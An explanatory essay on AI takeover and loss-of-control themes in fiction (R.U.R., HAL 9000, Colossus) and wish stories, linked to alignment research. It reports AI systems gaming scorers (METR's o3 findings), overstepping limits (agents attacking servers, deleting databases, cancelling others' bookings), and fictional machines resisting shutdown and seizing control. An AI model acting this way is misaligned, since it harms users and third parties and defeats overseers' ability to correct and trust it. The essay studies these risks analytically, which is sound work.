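# AI takeover in WarGames, the Terminator films and stories of wishes gone wrong, and what they taught the public about AI risk

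## Films about AI takeover and the questions to ask of them

An AI takeover is an event in which an artificial intelligence (AI) system gains enough power that people can no longer overrule it. Science fiction has told versions of this story for about a century. Since 1970, several well-known films have told it about a computer in charge of a country's nuclear weapons. In *WarGames* (1983) that computer is WOPR, which cannot tell a simulated war from a real one. In *The Terminator* (1984) and its sequels it is Skynet, which starts a nuclear war against humanity. Politicians, journalists and AI researchers still mention these films when they discuss real AI systems, some to warn people and others to complain that the comparison is misleading. Wish stories, which are much older, also come up in these discussions. In them, someone gets exactly what they asked for but not what they wanted, as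 King Midas did when everything he touched turned to gold.

Researchers and regulators more often write "loss of control" than "takeover", though the two overlap heavily. According to *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026), discussions of losing control typically concern takeovers by capable AI systems with the wrong goals. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and colleagues, in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), use the term for scenarios in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, quoted in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control in AI* (2025), defines it more practically as people losing the ability to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". Neither definition requires that anyone die. The outcomes in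 *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) include futures in which humanity survives but no longer matters much. *Colossus: The Forbin Project* (1970) ends in roughly this way, with a defence computer ruling the people it was supposed to protect.

In February 2026 Bengio and colleagues judged that current systems showed early signs of the relevant abilities, but not at the level needed for a loss of control. They also said that experts disagree about how likely such scenarios are. They wrote this before the summer, when AI agents in a test at OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, found a way onto the internet and spent days attacking another company's servers.

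### Three plots that are easy to confuse

Someone who calls a piece of news "a Terminator scenario" may have any of three plots in mind. In the first, the machine comes to hate people, or to want what they have, and attacks them. In the second, the machine does what it was told, but the goal was badly worded. In the third, the machine has a sensible goal and no hostility toward people, but it makes a mistake and has so much power that the mistake kills people.

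A quick test is to imagine giving the machine better information. A computer that had mistaken a flock of geese for bombers would stand down. A computer with a badly worded goal would carry on, and would probably do more damage because it would be better at pursuing that goal. Better information would not stop a hostile machine either. These problems also need different fixes. Wording the goal carefully does not prevent an error like the one about the geese, but requiring a person to approve any attack may be enough to catch it.

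The plot about wording is the least familiar of the three, and the Soviet film *Teens in the Universe* (1974) is a good example. The people of a distant planet built robots to improve other robots. The robots went on to improve the people too, removing any trait that seemed to get in the way of happiness, including the drive to reproduce. The population died out, although nobody in the story was angry with anyone else.

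### Alignment, goals and the off switch

AI researchers have terms that help explain what goes wrong in such a story. *Alignment* means getting an AI system to pursue what its makers or users intend. A navigation program is aligned with a driver if it takes her to the airport by a route she is happy with. A *misspecified goal* is an objective that leaves out something the makers care about. For example, a school might reward a tutoring program only for high marks, and the program might then give pupils the answers. *Self-preservation as a means* occurs when a system avoids being shut down because it cannot reach its goal once it is switched off. The AI researcher Steve Omohundro gives the example of a machine whose only goal is to play chess, which would have a reason to get rid of anyone likely to unplug it.

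That last idea matters for the films because it means a machine could resist its makers without fearing death. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) summarises an argument by the philosopher Leonard Dung that takes the idea further. He holds that disempowering humanity would help with a wide range of goals, so a misaligned AI would try it almost whatever its goal was.

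The psychologist Steven Pinker and the AI researcher Yann LeCun both resist this argument. Pinker argues that natural selection gave humans their appetite for dominance and that a machine need not share it. LeCun sees no reason to build robots with a drive for self-preservation. These are good replies to a story in which a computer becomes conscious and wants to live. They are weaker against the chess machine, because nobody gave it a survival drive. Its reason to avoid being unplugged comes from its goal, combined with enough understanding of the world to know what unplugging does. An ordinary chess program has no such understanding and lets anyone switch it off. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith therefore limits his version of the argument to systems that combine advanced capabilities, the ability to make and carry out plans, and an awareness of their strategic situation. Computers in films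 nearly always have all three, but real machines have to be assessed case by case.

### Four questions, tried on R.U.R. and HAL 9000

Few films follow a single plot, so it helps to ask the same four questions about each. What did people tell the machine to do? How did it get power? Why did it act against people? What stopped it, or failed to?

The question about power deserves as much attention as the machine's motive, but it is easy to skip because motive makes for better drama. Bengio and colleagues hold that a loss of control would require an AI system with the necessary capabilities, a propensity to use them harmfully, and a deployment that gives it the opportunity. In the stories, people usually provide that opportunity.

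The worry that machines will take over is older than cinema. In Samuel Butler's novel *Erewhon* (1872), a cautious people ban machinery for fear of what it may become. Alan Turing, the British computing pioneer, cited the book in 1951 when he said that we should at some stage expect machines to take control. The machines in *Erewhon* never take control, as *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* points out in a footnote, so Turing remembered the story as worse than it was.

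The familiar story of a robot revolt begins with Karel Capek's *R.U.R. (Rossum's Universal Robots)*, a Czech play of 1920 that appeared in English in 1923 and introduced the word "robot". Capek's Robots are artificial creatures of flesh and blood that an island factory makes by the hundred thousand. Their only instruction is to work. The engineer who designed them wanted the cheapest possible worker, so he left out everything that did not help them work, including feelings.

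The Robots get power in stages, and people have a reason for each one. When American workmen smash the Robots that have replaced them, people give the Robots firearms to use against the workmen. Governments then buy Robots as soldiers. Universities petition for limits on production, but the shareholders refuse, and the governments want more Robots for their armies. By the time the Robots revolt, they outnumber people by at least a thousand to one. Dr. Gall, the factory's chief physiologist, is asked why nobody has demanded an end to production. He answers that no one has the courage, and that it is more convenient to let the Robots do the work.

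*R.U.R.* is a clear example of machines that attack because they are hostile to people. Gall has secretly altered a few hundred Robots to make them more like human beings, chiefly by changing their "irritability". One of them, Radius, says, "I want to be master over people." In their manifesto, the Robots call man a parasite and command all Robots to kill mankind. But they also order every Robot back to its job afterward because "Work must not be stopped", so they are still following their original instruction after the people who gave it are dead.

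In *R.U.R. (Rossum's Universal Robots)*, the characters disagree about the cause while they wait to die. Gall blames his experiment and the Europeans who taught Robots to fight. One of his colleagues blames only the Robots. Alquist, the builder, blames the whole group for wanting profit and progress. Capek seems to have sympathized more with Alquist. He thought critics made too much of the Robots, and a university web page about the play quotes his complaint that he was "much more interested in men than in Robots".

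The managers cannot stop the revolt. They electrify the garden railing, which kills a few attackers. They also plan to bargain with the only manuscript that explains how to make Robots, but the general manager's wife burned it that morning, hoping to end production. The Robots spare only Alquist, because he works with his hands.

HAL 9000, the computer in Stanley Kubrick's film *2001: A Space Odyssey* (1968), is harder to classify. It runs a spacecraft bound for Jupiter, and the job gives it power because it operates the doors, the pods and the life support. HAL reports a fault in the ship's antenna. The two astronauts who are awake, Dave Bowman and Frank Poole, come to suspect that the computer is mistaken and discuss disconnecting it. HAL learns of this by reading their lips. It kills Poole while he is outside the ship, cuts off life support to the hibernating crew, and refuses to let Bowman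 back in, telling him that the mission is too important for him to jeopardise.

The Take's *Why Does HAL Breakdown and Become Hostile to Humans in “2001”?* contrasts two explanations of HAL's behavior. Kubrick said in 1969 that HAL had "an acute emotional crisis" because it could not accept evidence that it was fallible. Arthur C. Clarke, who wrote the novel alongside the film, attributed HAL's behavior to conflicting orders. HAL's basic task is to report information accurately, but its superiors have ordered it to hide the purpose of the voyage from Bowman and Poole. With the crew dead, HAL would have nobody to lie to and could follow both orders.

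Kubrick's HAL breaks down much as a proud man might, while Clarke's has a misspecified goal. HAL's remark about the mission suggests another reading, in which it protects itself because it can't finish the voyage if it is disconnected. If its mistaken antenna report was unintentional, the trouble began with an ordinary error by a machine that controlled the air supply.

The film does not settle the matter, apparently on purpose. Gelmis recounts in *The Film Director as Superstar* that Kubrick removed a planned narrator, and that Kubrick told Gelmis only forty minutes of the film's two hours and forty minutes contain dialogue. I think Clarke's explanation fits the events better than Kubrick's, though I hesitate to say so because Kubrick directed the film.

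 Viewers who never read the novel hear of the secret orders only in a recorded message that plays once HAL is finished.

Bowman stops HAL because he can reach its hardware. He gets into the ship through an emergency airlock, climbs into the computer's core and pulls out its modules one at a time while it pleads for its life. *2001*, an online essay about the scene, describes man and computer as trading places, with Bowman now killing almost without a word.

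### Why the villain became a missile computer

HAL could kill the crew of one ship, but later film computers could kill nearly everybody, a change explained by the Cold War. For four decades the United States and the Soviet Union kept nuclear weapons ready for use against each other, and the films borrow terms from their strategists. A *first strike* is a surprise nuclear attack meant to destroy the enemy's weapons before the enemy can use them. A *second strike* is the victim's reply with whatever weapons have survived. *Deterrence* is the attempt to prevent an attack by convincing the enemy that a second strike will follow.

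Deterrence therefore depends on what the enemy believes, and the enemy has two reasons to doubt that the other side would strike back. First, a missile flies from one continent to another in about half an hour, so leaders have very little time to check the warning and give an order, and the attack may kill them before they do. Second, a president whose country is already destroyed gains nothing by killing millions more people, so an attacker might gamble that he would refuse to retaliate. A computer that launches by itself removes both doubts, because it can respond immediately and does not depend on anyone's decision. Unfortunately, this also means that people cannot overrule it, so a false warning would lead it to start a nuclear war.

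Kubrick had already filmed this logic in *Dr. Strangelove* (1964), where a Soviet device with no mind responds automatically to any nuclear attack and nobody can switch it off. Kubrick doubted that anyone could foresee every possible nuclear accident. In a passage reprinted in The Marginalian's *November 27, 1965* (2013), he calls the strategists "never as inventive as reality".

A missile computer also lets a screenwriter answer the question about power in a single scene. Capek needed ten years, several wars and millions of Robots to put humanity at risk, but a government can give a defence computer that power with one decision, and has a respectable reason to do so. Harlan Ellison used the idea in his 1967 short story "I Have No Mouth, and I Must Scream", in which American, Soviet and Chinese war computers merge and kill all but five people. Colossus reached the screen in 1970, WOPR in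 1983 and Skynet in 1984. Skynet returned in *Terminator 2* in 1991, the year the Soviet Union broke up.

### The friendly machines

These films are a selection, since fiction also has many helpful machines, including R2-D2 in *Star Wars* (1977), the android Data in *Star Trek: The Next Generation* and the small rubbish-collecting robot in *WALL-E* (2008). Isaac Asimov gave his robots built-in laws against harming people, which rules out the plot of *R.U.R.* In Robert Heinlein's novel *The Moon Is a Harsh Mistress* (1966), a computer that has grown far beyond its original job helps the Moon's prisoners win their freedom, and the narrator considers it his best friend.

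Takeover stories also show only some of the takeovers one could imagine. The philosopher Nick Bostrom describes a "good story bias" towards scenarios that make a good plot, and a takeover that finished in an afternoon would give a film little to show. This is one reason to be wary of *fictional evidence*, which means treating a story's events as data about what would really happen. Stories about friendly robots are no better as evidence, though engineers seem to prefer them. When the robotics researcher Omar Mubin and colleagues counted mentions of famous fictional robots in engineering papers, they found 121, of which 60 were utopian and 21 dystopian. WALL-E had 20 mentions, HAL had 15 and the Terminator had two.

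## Wishes granted too literally, from King Midas to Norbert Wiener and Stuart Russell

In 1960, the mathematician Norbert Wiener was already using several wish stories to warn readers of *Science* about machines that learn, in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (Wiener, 1960). The stories prove nothing about real machines, but they make good textbook examples because most people know the plots. AISafety.info's introductory article *How do fictional stories illustrate AI misalignment* groups King Midas, the sorcerer's apprentice, literal genies and some golem legends together as illustrations of how AI could go wrong. The grouping is fair, but it hides a difference between the stories that matters to anyone trying to prevent such disasters.

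### Midas, the apprentice and the monkey's paw

King Midas asks the god Dionysus to make everything he touches turn to gold. His bread and wine turn to gold, and in many modern versions so does his daughter, whom Nathaniel Hawthorne added in the nineteenth century. In Ovid's version, Midas suffers only hunger and thirst, and the god lets him wash the gift off in a river. As Barath Raghavan and Bruce Schneier (2026) point out in *AIs as Modern Genies*, the gods did not cheat him. The fault lies in the word "everything", which covers food, and Midas did not think to ask for an exception.

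In Goethe's poem "The Sorcerer's Apprentice" (1797), a boy who has to fetch water while his master is out uses one of the master's spells to make a broom do it. The broom does the job well until the tub is full, when the boy finds that he has forgotten the words that stop it. He splits the broom with an axe, which leaves two brooms fetching water until the master comes home. The boy's order causes trouble only because he can't stop the broom once the tub is full.

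W. W. Jacobs's story "The Monkey's Paw" (1902) is the grimmest. A soldier back from India shows an English couple a dried paw that grants three wishes to each of three owners. The first owner used his last wish to ask for death. The father wishes for £200. Soon afterwards, machinery kills their son at the factory where he works, and the company, without admitting responsibility, sends the parents £200. This time the wish brings exactly the amount requested and stops by itself, but the father would have objected to how the money reached him.

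With some effort, all three requests can be described as missing a condition: "except food", "until the tub is full" and "without hurting anyone". But different precautions would have caught the problems. Midas could have tested his wish by picturing the result, a table laid with metal bread. The apprentice needed control of the broom while it was working. Picturing £200 on the kitchen table would not have warned the father, because the harm lay in how the money came to him.

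Wiener adds a tale from the *Arabian Nights* in which a fisherman opens a sealed jar and frees a jinni who has sworn to kill his rescuer. The fisherman survives by tricking him back into the jar. The tale does not really belong with the others, because the jinni is hostile, like the Robots in *R.U.R.*, and nobody makes a badly worded wish.

### Wiener's war machine

Wiener had founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in machines and living things. In 1960 he disputed the belief that nothing comes out of a machine except what people put into it, and that people can therefore always step in and change its course. His counterexample was a checkers program written by Arthur Samuel of IBM. The program scored every legal move on factors such as pieces won and freedom to move, then played the one with the highest score. It could also review past games and change how much each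 factor counted, according to what had led to wins. After ten to twenty hours of play, it was clearly better at checkers than Samuel.

Wiener worried mainly about speed, because people might work out what a machine was doing only after it had finished. He compared such people to a patient with locomotor ataxia, whose muscles are sound but who cannot stand up because he cannot feel where his limbs are. Similarly, a machine's owner can have a working off switch but no information showing that he should use it. In Wiener's example, a bottle factory programmed for maximum output might bankrupt its owner with unsaleable bottles before he learned that he should have stopped production six months earlier.

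This is the setting for Wiener's best-known demand. If people use a machine that acts too fast and too irrevocably for them to intervene, they had better be sure that "the purpose put into the machine is the purpose which we really desire". Much of the argument depends on their being unable to intervene. An owner who sees every delivery of bottles and can halt the line at once can live with a rather poor statement of what he wants, but without that control he has to get the statement right the first time.

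Wiener thought it quite likely that people would use learning machines to decide when to push the button in a nuclear war. Such a machine would have to learn from war games, as officers do, because enough real nuclear wars to teach it anything would probably have wiped out humanity. If the rules for winning the game differ from what a country wants, the machine may learn to win on points at the cost of everything the country cares about, including its survival.

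Suppose the rules award a point for every enemy missile base destroyed, and the side with more points wins. A plan that destroys forty bases and loses thirty-nine wins by one point. The score is the same whether or not anyone in either country is still alive. More practice will not correct this, because it makes the machine better at scoring points.

Four years later, in *God and Golem, Inc.* (1964), Wiener explained why people might write such rules. No officer had fought a war in which both sides used atomic weapons, so estimates of the damage to cities, hunger and disease were guesswork. People who gave low estimates could pass for patriots. If nuclear war made no sense, generals would lose much of their purpose, and missile companies would lose an ideal customer, since every missile used has to be replaced. He thought many people would therefore repeat the mistake in "The Monkey's Paw",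 where the father wishes for £200 without asking that his son be kept safe.

Wiener had little evidence about real governments. He wrote only that he knew of nothing to contradict the assumption that the United States or the Soviet Union was toying with such machines. His argument about the rules does not depend on that assumption, but readers could easily conclude that he had inside knowledge.

In the book Wiener also considered the fashionable remedy of his day, the failsafe, which makes a device break down harmlessly. A pump, for instance, can fail by emptying itself instead of exploding. He thought failsafes were useful against dangers engineers already understood, but of very little value against those they had not recognised. He preferred to keep a person involved. He wrote that he would hate to ride in the first car that steered itself unless it had a handle he could grab before it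 hit a tree. He doubted that anyone could write down complete rules for good machine translation, so he wanted an expert translator to correct the machine and teach it as a schoolteacher teaches pupils.

### Russell's extreme values and a car in a hurry

In *Of myths and moonshine* (2014), the computer scientist Stuart Russell put the wish story into mathematical terms. He wrote that when a system chooses values for *n* variables but its objective depends on only *k* of them, it will often set the rest to extreme values. If people care about one of those remaining variables, they may dislike the solution very much. Russell compared this to the stories of the genie, the apprentice and Midas, in which "you get exactly what you ask for, not what you want".

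A system can push a quantity to an extreme even when its objective does not mention it, because in practice that quantity is connected to the one the objective measures. Letting the neglected quantity get a little worse often improves the measured one a little. Since the objective does not penalize the damage, the system continues until it reaches a physical limit.

A self-driving car, for example, has to cover 60 km and cannot go faster than 180 km/h. At *v* km/h the trip takes 3600/*v* minutes, so if the car's only instruction is to minimise the minutes, it will drive at 180 km/h and arrive in 20 minutes.

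The passenger also cares about noise, fuel, pedestrians and arriving alive. Suppose that all of this together amounts to a harm of 0.002*v*², measured in minutes, so that a harm of 10 is as bad as being ten minutes late. At 180 km/h the harm is about 65, more than three times the journey time. The car ignored it because nobody had put it into the objective. If the car instead minimises

3600/*v* + 0.002*v*²

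then the best speed is the one where going slightly faster adds as much harm as it saves in time. Setting the derivative to zero gives 3600/*v*² = 0.004*v*, so *v*³ = 900,000 and *v* is about 97 km/h. The trip now takes 37 minutes, and the harm has dropped to about 19.

| What the car minimises | Top speed (km/h) | Speed chosen (km/h) | Minutes | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minutes only | 180 | 180 | 20 | 65 |
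| Minutes only | 300 | 300 | 12 | 180 |
| Minutes plus harm | 180 or 300 | 97 | 37 | 19 |
| Minutes plus a tenth of the harm | 180 | 180 | 20 | 65 |

In the second row, the car has a better engine. The trip becomes 8 minutes shorter but the harm nearly triples, so the more capable machine leaves the passenger worse off. When the objective includes harm, the car doesn't use the extra power. In the last row, the designer included harm but gave it a tenth of its proper weight, and the car still drives at top speed. (The formula alone would give 208 km/h, which the car cannot reach.) Including everything that matters in the objective is therefore not enough if the weights are badly wrong.

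This car would not cause humanity to lose control, because its passenger would notice the speed within a minute and brake. Russell's larger argument needs more than this example. AI Impacts' *Stuart Russell's description of AI risk* (2017) quotes the two premises he stated before the mathematics. The first is that human values are very difficult to pin down, and the second is that any sufficiently capable system will preserve itself and acquire resources as a means to its goal. Under the second premise, a sufficiently capable car would keep its passenger from braking. Russell stressed that his concern was the ability to make good decisions in the service of the wrong objective, not "spooky emergent consciousness".

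A reader could accept the mathematics and still think the danger modest, because the calculation about the car doesn't show whether people will stay able to stop these systems. Readers who expect that they will can treat the extremes Russell describes as a nuisance for engineers, while those who expect capable systems to resist correction will see a reason to get the objective right beforehand.

### Yudkowsky's Outcome Pump and Bostrom's smiles

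Adding one term fixed the car, but Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, argues in *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* (2007) that with a powerful enough wish-granter the additions would never end. He imagines a mindless device called the Outcome Pump, which contains a small time machine that resets time unless the outcome its user has specified occurs. The device can also make an outcome more likely without guaranteeing it. If it resets 99 per cent of the futures in which a coin lands heads and 1 per cent of those in which it lands tails, the odds go from even to 99 to 1 in favour of tails.

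Suppose your elderly mother is inside a burning building and you cannot go in because you use a wheelchair. The Pump cannot take instructions in English, so you show it a photograph of her and set it to favour futures in which she is further from the centre of the building. The gas main explodes and throws her body high into the air, which increases her distance from the centre very quickly.

You might rule out explosions, but then she falls from a second-floor window and breaks her neck. You might require that she survive, but you also care whether she is burned, whether the rescue leaves her traumatised, and whether she ever sees her family again. You would reluctantly let the dog die to save her, but you would not want a stranger to die in her place. Yudkowsky concludes that "there is no safe wish smaller than an entire human morality." Each patch records one more of your judgments, and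 you can't list them all because you don't know in advance which ones will matter.

The Pump even has a regret button, and it is set to avoid nearly all futures in which the user presses it. In the story it succeeds because a burning beam falls on the user before he can reach the button. Yudkowsky has built the apprentice's problem into the objective, since a device that treats being stopped as a bad outcome can avoid that outcome by preventing anyone from pressing its stop button.

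How much of human morality a wish has to include depends on how many routes are open to whoever grants it. The Pump can use any path that physics allows, including some that no person would think of, so the conclusion that a wish must include an entire morality follows more easily for the Pump than for most machines. A firefighter with a ladder has perhaps a dozen ways of getting someone out, so a decent one is safe to ask even if he disagrees with you about dogs or religion. Yudkowsky partly allows for this by treating genies that are neither very powerful nor very intelligent as a separate kind.

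The philosopher Nick Bostrom called this kind of failure *perverse instantiation* in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). A superintelligent system satisfies the criteria of its goal in a way that violates the intentions of the programmers who defined it. In his example, programmers give a system the goal of making people smile, and it paralyses their facial muscles into permanent grins. The programmers forbid it to interfere with the muscles, so it stimulates the part of the brain that controls them. When they change the goal to making people happy, it implants electrodes in the pleasure centres of people's brains.

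Bostrom's cases are more extreme than the monkey's paw, but harder to dismiss as bad luck. The couple in Jacobs's story could have inherited the £200 from an uncle, whereas the system in *Superintelligence* chooses electrodes because they satisfy its goal better than anything that would make people happy in the ordinary way.

### The objection that machines now understand us

These arguments all predate ChatGPT, and the literal genie may seem outdated to anyone who has used a recent language model, a program that learns from enormous amounts of text to answer in ordinary language. A person who asks one for help getting a relative out of a burning building will be advised to call the fire brigade. *Alignment is proven tractable* argues that language models "are, by and large, not excessively literal, as a genie would be". Its example is a child who asks where to find the farm that the family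 dog went to. A literal answer would be that there is probably no farm, but the model worked out the situation and told the child to ask their parents. The paper does not claim that this solves alignment, only that it makes the problem one that people can work on.

This is a good objection to some of what people still write about genies. Raghavan and Schneier say that grasping the unstated context of a request is "not yet among" AI's skills. The request about the dog on the farm depends on such context, and the model handled it as a tactful adult would. Designers can also use that understanding. Nobody could write out everything that makes a rescue acceptable, but a model trained on millions of accounts of human life can compare two rescues and usually pick the one people would prefer.

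Bostrom had answered a version of the objection before such models existed. He wrote that his system may well understand that electrodes are not what the programmers meant, but its goal is to make people happy, not to do what the programmers meant. Yudkowsky makes a similar distinction in a note he added to his essay in May 2024. His point concerned how much one would have to get a superintelligence to want, and he says it would be false to read him as claiming that such a system could not understand or predict human values.

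So a system can understand an intention without pursuing it, just as a burglar can understand a "Private" sign and go in anyway. Researchers have to measure whether real AI systems do this, and the relevant behaviour is *specification gaming*, which means meeting the letter of an objective or test in a way its designers did not intend.

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, published one such measurement in June 2025, titled *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking*. ("Reward hacking" is another name for much the same behaviour.) It had given OpenAI's o3, then a leading model, a set of automatically scored research-engineering tasks. In one task, o3 had to make a program run faster. It searched the scoring software for the correct answer, which had already been calculated, returned that answer as its own, and disabled the part of the process that would have let the scorer measure the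 program's true speed. METR found that o3 cheated in about 30 per cent of 128 attempts at these tasks. When METR later asked o3 whether its actions fitted the user's intentions, it answered no all ten times.

Those ten answers count against the view that an AI will do what people want as long as it understands what they want. But the 30 per cent is not a general rate of cheating. On a broader set of software tasks, METR caught the same model cheating in under 1 per cent of attempts, and it suggested that the difference arose because o3 could see the scoring code in the research tasks. o3 is also an old model by now, and later models may do better or worse. And an answer given afterwards does not prove what went on in the system while it was working.

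A likely cause is the way companies train these models. In *reinforcement learning*, software scores a model's attempts and adjusts the model to make high-scoring behaviour more common. If the score comes from an automatic test, training encourages code that fools the test as much as code that works. A model may therefore understand a carefully phrased request and still try to fool the test, because the training score was itself a wish, and the software applied it literally. A person judging the work, like Wiener's schoolteacher, would catch some of this, but people can also be fooled, and then training encourages the model to fool them.

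### Genies in 2026

In *Why AI Needs a "Genie Coefficient"* (July 2026), Schneier and Raghavan proposed measuring how genie-like AI systems are. They named the measure after the Gini coefficient, which economists use to measure inequality. They focus mainly on AI agents, systems that take actions such as sending email or spending money, often without checking back before they finish.

They divide the failures into two kinds, which helps answer the objection about understanding. A "Dionysus genie" takes the request too literally, so that someone who asks for coffee becomes the owner of a coffee plantation. A "golem genie" does exactly what the user wanted but does harm along the way, for example by hacking an airline to book a seat on a full flight. Better understanding of language should make the first kind rarer, and it probably has. It does much less to prevent the second, because the agent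 that hacks the airline already understands that its user wants a seat.

Most of the examples in Schneier and Raghavan's essay are hypothetical, but one is real. The programmer Simon Willison asked an Anthropic model to find the cause of a stray scroll bar in a web application. The model found the bug, but along the way it opened browsers, wrote its own screenshot tool, built a page to reproduce the fault and started a local web server, none of which he had asked for. Nothing bad happened, but the same persistence could do harm if a model had access to someone's bank account.

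Liming Zhu, a research director at CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, describes in the agency's *AI Alignment* an Australian who asked a personal AI assistant to book gym classes. The assistant discovered that the booking software did not enforce the limits it displayed to human visitors, and it booked further ahead than the rules allowed. When the user asked to move up a waiting list, it cancelled another customer's reservation. This is the plot of "The Monkey's Paw" with smaller stakes, since the user gets the place because a stranger loses one.

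These essays rely on anecdotes about the gym, the OpenAI agents that broke into the company Hugging Face in July, and an agent that deleted a firm's database and all its backups in April. Nobody can turn such cases into a rate without knowing, for example, how many agents booked classes that week without trouble. Raghavan and Schneier say the agent that deleted the database had run into a problem and was trying to solve it, which sounds at least as much like a blunder as like a wish granted too literally. Their own proposed measure excludes plain failures, such as returning the second quarter's figures to someone who asked for the third's.

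The coefficient is still a proposal, and no results exist yet. Schneier and Raghavan would test agents in a sealed copy of a real system, with tempting shortcuts and some tasks that no agent could complete honestly. Throughout, they would compare what the agent did with what a reasonable person would have taken the request to mean. They would weight each failure by the harm it would cause and judge an agent by its worst behaviour. They would also check that it gets the job done, since an agent that refused every request would otherwise get a perfect score.

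Midas is to blame for his foolish wish, and generations of children have learned from his story to be careful what they wish for. Under Schneier and Raghavan's proposal, users are responsible only for the plain meaning of their requests. If the system violates that meaning, the system is at fault, so a modern Midas could complain of a faulty product.

Zhu is more interested in prevention. He suggests that a genie should have to explain how it intends to grant a wish before doing so, and that a person or another AI system should inspect the plan. This would have saved the family in "The Monkey's Paw". Nobody can list every bad way to grant a wish in advance, as Yudkowsky's burning building shows, but recognising one is much easier. Anyone who reads "cancel somebody else's booking" in a plan can see what is wrong with it. Zhu links the idea to Yoshua Bengio's proposal for a "Scientist AI",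 which would have no goals of its own and would only estimate the consequences of what other systems were about to do.

Inspection runs into the problem of speed that Wiener raised, because a person cannot read the plans of an agent that makes thousands of decisions an hour. A supervising AI could keep up, but Zhu concedes that it might be wrong. He would therefore combine it with ordinary software rules, security controls and monitoring, prefer reversible actions, and require human approval for critical steps.

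## Colossus and other machines that protect people by ruling them

In *Colossus: The Forbin Project* (1970), the American government hands its nuclear missiles to a computer that nobody can switch off, hoping to make war impossible. This removes the human approval that Zhu wants to keep. The computer prevents war by taking over the world. Joseph Sargent directed the film, which is based on D. F. Jones's novel *Colossus* (1966) and tells much the same story.

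### A defence computer with no off switch

The characters describe the computer's job in two ways. In the novel, the President tells the world that its defence is now "the responsibility of a machine", a line quoted by Kirkus Reviews (1967). Near the end of the film, Colossus describes its job more broadly, saying "The object in constructing me was to prevent war" in a passage from RetroZap's *Colossus*. The difference matters once keeping the peace means killing Americans. A computer that only had to defend the United States would have no reason to kill them, but one that had to prevent war might. Nobody notices the difference at the start because they want the defence in order to prevent war.

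The government gives Colossus its authority in a single step. Its designer, Dr. Charles Forbin, seals it inside the Rocky Mountains with its own nuclear reactor and a radioactive barrier. It monitors the world's communications through more than 100,000 sensors and other devices. At first it can launch the missiles but cannot aim them, according to *Colossus / Unity / World Control, the AI*, a Sci-fi Interfaces review of the film's technology.

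The same review finds only the missing off switch hard to believe. In *Evil AI @ The Movies* (2007), the AI researcher David Pynadath suggests that Colossus lacks one because it came from a military programme whose designers feared Soviet interference more than they feared the machine. HAL came from a space programme and had a mechanism that let an astronaut disconnect it. An enemy could bribe or threaten whoever controlled an off switch. Sealing the computer also means the President never has to decide whether to retaliate. An essay in the magazine Reactor therefore treats the film less as a warning about AI than as a story about people who want to avoid hard decisions.

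### How Colossus takes control

Soon after Forbin switches it on, Colossus reports that another system exists, a similar Soviet computer called Guardian. Both machines ask for a link, and the two governments agree. The computers start with multiplication tables, but within hours they are exchanging mathematics that no human can follow, and the governments cut the link for fear of losing secrets.

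Colossus demands that the governments restore the link. When they refuse, it launches a missile at a Soviet oil field, and Guardian launches one at an air force base in Texas. The governments give in. Colossus shoots down the Soviet missile, but the American one destroys the oil field and a nearby town. Sci-fi Interfaces points out that the Soviets had already been trying to reconnect Guardian but ran out of time.

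From then on, people do most of the computers' work for them. Pynadath jokes that Colossus could have managed with one rule: "If X does not give me Y, then nuke X." Soviet agents kill Guardian's designer because the machines threaten Moscow. Technicians build Colossus a voice and install cameras so that it can watch Forbin. The two governments begin re-aiming their missiles at countries that Colossus does not yet control.

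Colossus is able to rule because nobody can suspect it of bluffing, as an enemy might suspect a president. The government wanted this quality, but it means that Colossus's threats convince Washington as well as Moscow.

Forbin's team tries to stop Colossus in two ways. Programmers try to overload it with a doctored test program, and it orders their execution. Meanwhile, crews re-aiming the missiles secretly replace the triggers with fakes. Colossus knows about this too, but lets them think the plan is working until its first worldwide broadcast, when it detonates two missiles and kills thousands of people. It then tells Forbin that he will come to love it. He answers "Never!" in the film, but Jones ends the novel with a less certain "Never?"

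### Why preventing war leads to ruling people

Colossus's actions suggest an argument that it never states in full. Wars begin when people who command weapons decide to use them, so a computer that must prevent war has a reason to take command of the weapons. Anyone who can cut its link or disable its missiles might return that command to people, so it has to stop them and protect itself in order to prevent war. Countries that Colossus does not control can still fight each other, so it must control them as well. People may also change their minds later, so its rule has to be permanent. Strange Horizons, a science fiction magazine, gives a shorter version of the argument, in which humanity is the greatest source of war and Colossus must therefore control humanity to have peace.

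None of these steps depends on hatred or a factual mistake. A reason to care about freedom would interrupt the argument, but the goal requires only peace. The publicity promised an age in which "peace is compulsory, freedom is forbidden", according to Fonts In Use, a typography website.

Some invented figures show how much that omission can matter. Suppose the chance of nuclear war is 1 per cent a year while people control the missiles, or about 63 per cent over a century. A computer that people could still overrule might reduce the yearly chance to 0.1 per cent, or about 10 per cent over the century. A computer that nobody could overrule might reduce it to 0.01 per cent, or about 1 per cent over the century.

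Someone who valued both peace and freedom might well choose the computer that people can overrule, since it removes most of the risk of war. A machine that counts only wars would choose absolute rule, because that reduces the risk further and the loss of freedom doesn't count against it. This is an example of Russell's point about neglected variables, since freedom is left out of the machine's goal and goes to an extreme.

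In the broadcast, which TCM's *The Forbin Project* reproduces, Colossus predicts that people will complain of losing their freedom. It replies that freedom is an illusion and that they are losing only "the emotion of pride". It understands what people want but gives it no weight, as Bostrom said a system with the wrong goal might.

In the broadcast, Colossus also defends the killing, saying that it had to destroy thousands of people to prevent millions of deaths later. Sci-fi Interfaces takes this argument seriously. It estimates that war has killed between 150 million and 1 billion people in human history, and reasons that a machine comparing death tolls would sacrifice a million lives to prevent another billion deaths. It adds that people already accept some coercion for someone's own good, such as snatching a toddler away from a busy road.

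The comparison with the toddler is weaker than it looks. A parent can see the traffic, but the film gives almost no evidence that Colossus can predict wars. A parent's authority also ends when the child grows up, whereas Colossus sets no date for giving up power. Jones later supplied something like one. According to EBSCO's *The Colossus Trilogy*, his second sequel ends with Colossus guarding humanity only until people have learned to guard themselves. Sci-fi Interfaces concedes that the real Cold War ended without a nuclear war or a computer dictator, though luck may have had a lot to do with it.

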